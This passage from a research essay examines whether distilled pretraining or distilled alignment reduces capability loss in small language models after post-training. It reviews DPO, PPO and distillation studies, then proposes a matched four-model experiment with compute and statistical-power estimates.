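Gao and colleagues attribute the result to training the student in the situations it will meet in use. That explains why teacher-written text did badly, but not why the rejected responses, which the student did not write either, did almost as well as the student's own.

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 students of 7 to 72 billion parameters with DPO, using verified teacher answers as the preferred responses. Wrong answers from smaller models worked better as the rejected responses than wrong answers from the student or its original version. For the 14B student, replacing its original version's wrong answers with those of a 1B Llama model raised its success rate on coding problems from 59.7% to 63.3%.

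A student's own text can also be too poor to learn from. In *Speculative Knowledge Distillation*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) point out that a teacher may give inaccurate feedback on text unlike anything it would write, especially early in training. They have the student propose each token, and the teacher replaces any that is not among its 25 most likely. This method usually beat both purely on-policy distillation and distillation on fixed answers. Xu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a dataset's own answers consistently beat fine-tuning on teacher-written ones.

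Both studies measured how well students learned specific tasks, such as translation, mathematics or coding. They don't show whether the students forgot less.

### Should alignment come before distillation?

Because the push on unlikely tokens is weak, training a student on its own text will hardly teach it behaviour it almost never shows. Cha and Cho (2025) base their argument in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* on this problem. They say distillation keeps a large model's common responses and drops many of its rare ones. If a developer distils first and aligns afterwards, the small model may have lost some of the behaviour that alignment is supposed to encourage.

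They identify two obstacles, the first of which is sampling. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a good response, reinforcement learning will almost never have the opportunity to reward it.

The second is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In PPO, this is $\beta\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$, which grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero. Cha and Cho acknowledge that real probabilities rarely reach zero, and the penalty grows slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in ten adds a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln(100{,}000) = 1.15$, which a large enough reward would outweigh.

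They also argue that DPO barely trains on a pair whose preferred response is rare in the reference model, which is only partly right. The DPO weight above starts at 0.5 for every pair when the reference is a copy of the student, however rare the preferred response is. If that response starts out 100 times less likely than the rejected one, the weight falls to 0.39 with $\beta = 0.1$, or 0.01 with $\beta = 1$, by the time training has made them equally likely. Training slows down only after most of the improvement, although the slowdown can come sooner for long responses, where the ratios can be far more extreme.

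In a toy experiment, Cha and Cho tested whether to align a model before or after distilling it. The data formed eight clusters. A model with six clusters represented the large model, and one with three or four represented the distilled model. The researchers rewarded samples close to one chosen cluster. Over 20 runs per setting, aligning the larger model and then distilling it generally gave higher and more consistent rewards than distilling first.

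They then compared two pipelines using SmolLM2 models. In one, they distilled a 360-million-parameter model into a 135-million one, then aligned the smaller model with PPO or on-policy DPO. In the other, they aligned the 360-million model first and then distilled it into a 135-million one. Aligning first gave higher rewards with both methods. With PPO, the final model also assigned higher probability to text from the original 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, which suggests that it kept more of the original's range. With DPO, aligning first made that probability slightly lower.

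The recommended pipeline is an example of alignment distillation, despite what the title may suggest, because the small model is distilled from a larger, aligned one. Training a distilled model directly on rewards or preferences did worse. If this result is general, distilled pretraining could make direct alignment harder, and using an aligned teacher could avoid the problem.

The language-model experiment is a weak test of that idea. The reward was the probability that another small SmolLM2 model assigned to the text, and the researchers had trained that model to favour common text. The student therefore did not have to recover a rare behaviour. Every response began from the prompt "The", and the main results include no capability benchmarks.

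The distilled student also learned from text sampled at a temperature of 0.95, which makes rare words rarer. Gemma 2's students instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Training this way doesn't necessarily drop rare responses, and Goyal and colleagues found that it gave a base model a wider range of correct solutions.

### Would a plain base give the same results?

| Study | Base model | Distilled base? | Comparison | Capability result for alignment distillation |
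|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, ADPA | Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | DPO on the same data | 0.7 and 0.1 points higher over six tests |
| Nguyen and colleagues, cross-tokenizer method | Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | DPO with GPT-4's ratings | 1.6 points higher over six tests |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | No | DPO with GPT-4's ratings | 1.8 points higher over six tests |
| Nguyen and colleagues, logit matching | Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | DPO with GPT-4's ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 points lower |
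| | Llama 3.1 8B | No | DPO with GPT-4's ratings | 1.1 to 2.5 points lower |
| Tunstall and colleagues, Zephyr | Mistral 7B | Not stated | Mistral AI's instruct model | 1 to 9 points higher on four tests; no base scores |
| *Ministral 3* | Ministral 3 | Yes | A teacher without preference training | Better, without figures |
| Cha and Cho | SmolLM2 135M | Yes, in the comparison pipeline | Direct PPO or DPO | No benchmarks; more of the original's range kept with PPO, slightly less with DPO |

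The findings on Llama 3.2 1B may hold only for distilled bases. In the notation of the two-by-two table, comparisons on a fixed base with plain pretraining would measure $A$, the effect of alignment distillation alone, while comparisons on a distilled base measure $A + I$, where $I$ is any interaction between the two kinds of distillation.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment is the only one here that includes both a distilled base and a plain one. Their method beat DPO by about the same amount on each, so its benefit does not seem to require a distilled base. The comparison is rough, because the plain base is eight times larger and had a larger teacher. DPO with GPT-4's ratings is also not direct alignment, so neither gain is a clean measurement of $A$ or $A + I$.

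The results also bear on the familiar-teacher hypothesis. Gao and colleagues' teacher was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had pruned to make the student, Llama 3.2 1B, and had also used as one of the student's two pretraining teachers. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same student with a teacher that came from another company and used a different vocabulary. Gao and colleagues' student gained less over DPO than Nguyen and colleagues' did, but should have gained more if familiarity made a large difference. However, the two teams used different methods and preference data.

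## What experiment would separate the two?

The cleanest experiment would train four versions of one small model, one for each combination of plain or distilled pretraining with direct or distilled alignment. At a small scale this would take a few thousand GPU hours. Realigning the released base models, once directly and once with distillation, would take much less compute. It would show whether alignment distillation reduces their capability loss, but not what distilled pretraining contributes.

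### Start with the released base models

Google and Meta have published the weights of the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 base models, so anyone can post-train them. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of Gemma 2 2B on human-written responses and another on a larger model's responses to the same prompts. Both copies have the same base score, so the difference between their instruct scores measures $A + I$, the effect of alignment distillation on a distilled base.

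Applying the same two treatments to a base model pretrained without a teacher would measure $A$. SmolLM2 1.7B is a good candidate, since its developers describe no pretraining teacher. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) offers a template for this part. It fine-tunes SmolLM2 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four instruction datasets, keeping each model's training settings fixed so that only the data differ.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, provides checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Testing each checkpoint would show which stage weakens a capability. But neither project provides the direct alignment that the experiment needs, because both use preference data that includes UltraFeedback, a set of responses rated by GPT-4.

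These fine-tuning runs can need little compute. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on the original GSM8K training problems and on eight synthetic versions, which took one to two hours on a single workstation GPU. Full alignment would take longer, but a university group could still do it.

If Gemma 2 2B kept its capabilities equally well after direct alignment, something other than alignment distillation would have to explain its small loss. If it lost more, alignment distillation would be part of the explanation in that model. Neither result would measure $P$, the effect of distilled pretraining, because SmolLM2 and Gemma 2 also differ in size, training text and architecture.

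### What outside post-training has shown so far

Other teams have post-trained these base models, though not to answer this question. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) reports scores for Llama 3.2 3B before and after fine-tuning on MetaMathQA, a set of math problems with machine-written solutions.

| Test | Base | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.5 | 66.0 (+38.5) | 61.1 (+33.6) |
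| MMLU | 56.5 | 48.5 (−8.0) | 52.1 (−4.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.0 | 36.6 (−6.4) | 40.6 (−2.4) |
| PIQA | 76.6 | 74.5 (−2.1) | 74.2 (−2.4) |
| HumanEval | 28.7 | 15.0 (−13.6) | 25.0 (−3.7) |

Distilled pretraining did not prevent later training from damaging this base model. Meta's post-training raised the model's MMLU score by 5.4 points, while this training lowered it by 8. Both started from the same base, so most of that gap must come from post-training, although differences in testing may explain some of it. LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, roughly halved the drop in MMLU with training data from the same source.

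MetaMathQA covers only one skill, so these losses are weak evidence about ordinary alignment. Hermes 3, a general assistant that the company Nous Research made from the same base, suits the experiment better. The *Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B* repository is tagged "synthetic data" and "distillation", and Willison (2024) quotes the company as saying it trained larger Hermes 3 models on "primarily synthetically generated responses".

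Nous Research's *Hermes 3* model card gives no base scores, but the ARC-Challenge score of 44.1 and PIQA score of 76.4 it lists are both within one standard error of the base scores in the table. That suggests little loss on these two tests, though comparing two teams' measurements is risky. Interconnects' *On Nous Hermes 3 and classifying a "frontier model"* reports that when Ai2 researchers tested the 8B version of Hermes 3 by following its model card, it scored well behind Meta's instruct model, whereas Nous Research describes the two as comparable.

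*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports Gemma 2 2B's accuracy and calibration before and after fine-tuning on three instruction sets. On a French version of MMLU, accuracy rose from 37.6% to between 42.2% and 44.9%. A gain on this kind of test therefore doesn't require Google's post-training recipe.

Calibration depended much more on the data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.043 for the base model. It stayed near 0.05 after training on two of the sets but rose to 0.225 after training on the third, even though accuracy improved by 5.4 points.

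These projects show that the released base models can lose capability and that the choice of post-training matters a great deal. They don't isolate the teacher's effect, because none of them compares human-written with teacher-written responses to the same prompts.

### Four matched models

Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, came close to running half of the full experiment. They trained two 1.9B models on 100 billion tokens, one by next-token prediction and the other on probabilities from GLM-4-9B, a larger model. They then fine-tuned both on the same 10 billion tokens of instruction data. The distilled model scored slightly higher, averaging 38.3 on eight tests against 37.7 for the other model.

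This comparison can't measure any loss of capability, because Peng and colleagues report scores only after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the models partly because the base versions scored close to chance on tests such as MMLU. The full experiment would need tests on which even a weak base model scores above chance, and a second method of aligning each base model.

The table shows what the four models should share.

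| Stage | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Architecture, starting weights, text and its order | Plain or distilled loss |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts, number of training tokens, effort spent on tuning the settings | People or a larger model write the responses |
| Preference training | Pairs of responses, DPO settings | People or a larger model choose the better response |
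| Testing | Questions, prompts and scoring | Nothing |

Lu and Liu's paired runs already meet the pretraining conditions. The researchers should fix the weight on the distillation loss in a pilot study, before they see any post-training results. Otherwise they could choose the setting that happens to do the least harm. The pretraining text should predate the spread of chatbots as far as possible, so that the plain models don't learn assistant behaviour from it.

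The alignment stage is harder to match. A larger model may write longer answers than people do, so an equal number of examples would give its student more text to train on. The larger model may also make fewer mistakes. Independent raters could score both sets of responses for accuracy, which would help show whether any benefit comes from more accurate answers or from something else about the teacher's writing.

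For preference training, the researchers could collect responses from all four fine-tuned students and have both people and the teacher judge the same pairs of these responses. This avoids training small models on preferences about much larger models' writing. DPO is a better choice than RLHF here because it needs no reward model, and a large reward model would bring a teacher back into direct alignment.

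The main comparison should use unrelated teachers for pretraining and alignment. Repeating it with the same teacher at both stages would test the familiar-teacher hypothesis.

### Three additions

To separate real protection from the effect of a higher base score, the researchers could train another plain base for longer, until it matches the distilled one. Lu and Liu's results suggest this might take about 60% more tokens. With 80 billion tokens of plain training instead of 50 billion, their 1.7B model averaged 41.9%, roughly the level of the best distilled students.

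To test the effect of inherited weights, the researchers would also prune the 8B teacher to the student's size and train the result with and without distillation. With the bases that start from random weights, these models would cover every combination of starting point and loss. Muralidharan and colleagues' Minitron experiment lacked one of these combinations and did not post-train the alternatives.

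The last addition would replace the pretraining teacher with its instruct version. The researchers should measure the full change from the base model trained with the original teacher, so that they include any change made during pretraining.

### How much computing would it take?

With six operations per parameter for each token of training and two for each token the teacher processes, a 1.7B student and an 8B teacher would need these totals for 50 billion tokens of text:

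$$\text{student: } 6 \times (1.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{10}) = 5.1 \times 10^{20},$$

$$\text{teacher: } 2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (5 \times 10^{10}) = 8 \times 10^{20}.$$

Computing the teacher's predictions therefore takes more compute than training the student. The researchers can save the predictions and reuse them in repeated runs on the same text. Storing a number for every token in the vocabulary would be impractical, because Peng and colleagues calculated that 100 billion tokens of text would need 58.6 petabytes. Keeping only the most likely tokens, at most 100 per position, cut this to about 15 terabytes, so 50 billion tokens of text would need about half that.

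The estimates below assume three runs of each base model and an existing open model as the teacher. They convert operations to hours on an H100 chip, assuming the chip runs at 41% of its peak speed.

| Part | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three plain and three distilled bases | $3.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 2,600 |
| Three plain bases trained on 80 billion tokens | $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 1,700 |
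| Six pruned bases | $3.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 2,100 |
| Three bases with an instruct teacher | $2.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 1,600 |
| Total | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 8,000 |

The whole set would take about 2% of the 370,000 GPU hours Meta used to train Llama 3.2 1B. Alignment adds little computing, because fine-tuning a student on 100 million tokens takes 0.2% of the operations needed to pretrain it. The human-written responses could be the larger expense, because writing 10,000 of them at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

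A run this short would probably leave the models near chance on multiple-choice MMLU. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten 7B models trained on 210 billion tokens each averaged only 25.9% on that test, where guessing gives 25%. The same models averaged 37.5% in the cloze format. The small experiment should therefore use cloze MMLU and easier tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA. It would provide little evidence about mathematics or code.

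The experiment would also leave open whether its results apply to Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on 40 times as much text. Retraining only the three plain and three distilled base models on 1 trillion tokens each would take about 53,000 GPU hours, a seventh of what Llama 3.2 1B's training took.

### How large an effect could the tests detect?

A score from a limited number of questions is partly luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ independent right-or-wrong questions as

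$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 2.2 percentage points for a model that solves 60% of MBPP's 500 problems and 0.4 points for one that answers 70% of MMLU's 14,042 questions correctly. Gemma 2 9B scores close to 60% on MBPP and 70% on MMLU.

The effect of alignment distillation on one base compares two instruct scores. The other two effects each need four scores. $P$ uses two base and two instruct scores. The interaction uses four instruct scores, because the base scores cancel:

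$$I = S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00}.$$

If the four errors are independent and about equal, the combined standard error is twice that of one score, or 4.4 points on MBPP and 0.8 on MMLU. An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. An MBPP interaction would therefore have to reach about 12 points, far more than most of the differences in this literature.

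#### Comparing answers question by question

The errors in the four models' scores are correlated because all four answer the same questions. If a set happens to contain many hard problems, every model's score falls, but the differences between scores change much less. Researchers can use this by calculating the difference for each question and measuring how much it varies across questions.

Suppose a directly aligned model solves 300 of 500 problems and a distilled one solves 310. Treating the scores as independent gives the 2-point difference a standard error of 3.1 points. Comparing the models problem by problem gives a smaller standard error when they disagree on fewer problems. If they disagree on 50, with the distilled model solving 30 of those and the other solving 20, the standard error is 1.4 points. If they disagree on 200, it is 2.8 points.

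Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between two models' results on the same questions. If every pair in the experiment has correlation $\rho$, the standard error for four scores is

$$2\sqrt{1-\rho} \times \text{standard error of one score}.$$

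| Standard error, in points | MBPP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Four independent scores | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Four paired scores, $\rho = 0.5$ | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Four paired scores, $\rho = 0.75$ | 2.2 | 0.4 |

Models that share a base may well agree more often than Wang's typical pair. But even at a correlation of 0.75, an interaction would have to be at least about 6 points to be reliably detectable on MBPP, compared with about 1 point on MMLU.

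When a model's answers vary randomly, averaging its scores over several answers to each question reduces the standard error. For two typical models on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that pairing reduces the standard error of their difference from 6 points to 4, and that averaging as well reduces it to 1 or 2. Miller warns against making the model's output less random to get the same benefit, because that can change the score being measured.

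Standard errors on reading comprehension benchmarks need a further correction because several questions often share a passage. On DROP, Miller found that this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Luck in training

Comparing models question by question doesn't remove random variation from training. A different random seed changes the starting weights or the order of the examples, so the same recipe can produce a better or worse model. Madaan and colleagues' ten models differed only in starting weights, yet their scores had a typical standard deviation of 0.6 points on MMLU and 1.1 on HumanEval.

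Sharing a seed between paired runs can remove much of this variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a 3B model benefits from training on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the average score of the model trained without these sequences ranged from 54.0 to 54.5. The gain from adding them varied less, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

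Fine-tuning can be less predictable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned the same model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$, they calculate that detecting a difference of $\Delta$ between two recipes with 90% probability takes about

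$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each. Their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points means 40 runs per recipe for a difference of 3.2 points.

That experiment used LoRA on models with 20 to 36 billion parameters, and the unlucky run did badly mainly on logic questions and answer format. Fine-tuning a small model on ordinary assistant data may be steadier. If the runs vary independently, the 2 in the formula becomes a 4 for an effect calculated from four scores. Detecting a 2-point effect would take about 11 runs of each version if $\sigma$ is 1 point, but only 3 if it is 0.5. Three runs of each version are a reasonable start, and a pilot should show whether they are enough.

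Each of those runs should have its own separately pretrained base model. Fine-tuning one base ten times averages out random variation from fine-tuning, but not from pretraining.

### Equal alignment

A model that barely changes in post-training will lose little capability but will be a poor assistant. The experiment must therefore measure how much alignment each model achieved, which can vary widely. On one test in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B scored 22.2 after one form of supervised fine-tuning, 35.6 after another, and 56.5 after the second form plus DPO. Comparing capability losses at those three endpoints would mix the method's efficiency with the amount of alignment.

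One solution is to blend the weights of the base and instruct models:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

This is the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the instruct model at $\lambda = 1$. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) studies such partial adaptation in many models, including Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. In the experiment, the researchers would test each model at several values of $\lambda$, plot its capability loss against its alignment score, and compare the two methods at the same alignment score.

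For example, suppose direct alignment reaches an alignment score of 40 and loses 1.0 point of capability, while distilled alignment reaches 56 and loses 1.5. If the distilled model loses only 0.8 points when blended back to a score of 40, distillation reaches that score with less capability loss, even though its loss was larger before blending. These numbers are invented, and a blended model may behave differently from one that trained for less time. Checkpoints saved during training would help check for that difference.

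The alignment score should not come from the teacher, which might favour answers that resemble its own. Blind human comparisons would avoid this, and so would IFEval, which uses software to check whether a model followed instructions. The experiment should measure appropriate refusals separately, because two equally helpful models could differ in when they refuse.

### Testing the tests

A finding of no difference is useful only if the tests could have detected one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier procedure that includes a comparison with no true effect, another with a known effect, and preset limits within which a difference counts as negligible.

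The comparison with no true effect could be between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed. The known effect could be the damage from fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on MetaMathQA alone. Tests that missed this damage could not show that alignment is harmless.

The limits also need to be realistic. With a standard error of 0.55 points on MMLU, a 90% confidence interval extends 0.9 points either side of the estimate. We could show that an effect is smaller than 1 point only if the estimate fell within 0.1 points of zero. With a limit of 2 points, the estimate could be up to 1.1 points from zero.

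### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below apply to models with equal alignment scores. Positive values of $P$ and $A$ mean that distillation reduces the loss.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Alignment distillation lowers the cost | $A$ is positive, and $P$ is near zero. Teacher-written responses reduce the loss on plain and distilled bases alike. |
| Distilled pretraining lowers the cost | $P$ is positive, and $A$ is near zero. The distilled base also loses less than a plain base trained to the same score. |
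| The usual benchmarks miss the cost | All four models look unharmed on MMLU and similar tests, but lose factual recall, reading comprehension, calibration or output diversity. |
| The two kinds work only in combination | $P$ and $A$ are near zero, and $I$ is positive. If familiarity is the reason, $I$ is larger with the same teacher at both stages. |
| Inherited weights protect the model | Pruned bases lose less than bases that started from random weights, with or without distillation. |
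| An instruct teacher hides part of the cost | The measured change is small, but the change from the base taught by an ordinary teacher is larger. |
| Modern post-training does little harm | All four models keep their capabilities, even on the broader tests. |

Several of these could be true at once. If each kind of distillation prevents the same losses, both $P$ and $A$ will be positive and $I$ will be negative. Hidden losses could also follow a different pattern from visible ones. For example, teacher-written responses might protect MMLU scores while making the model's answers less varied. Researchers should therefore calculate $P$, $A$ and $I$ separately for each capability instead of relying on an average.
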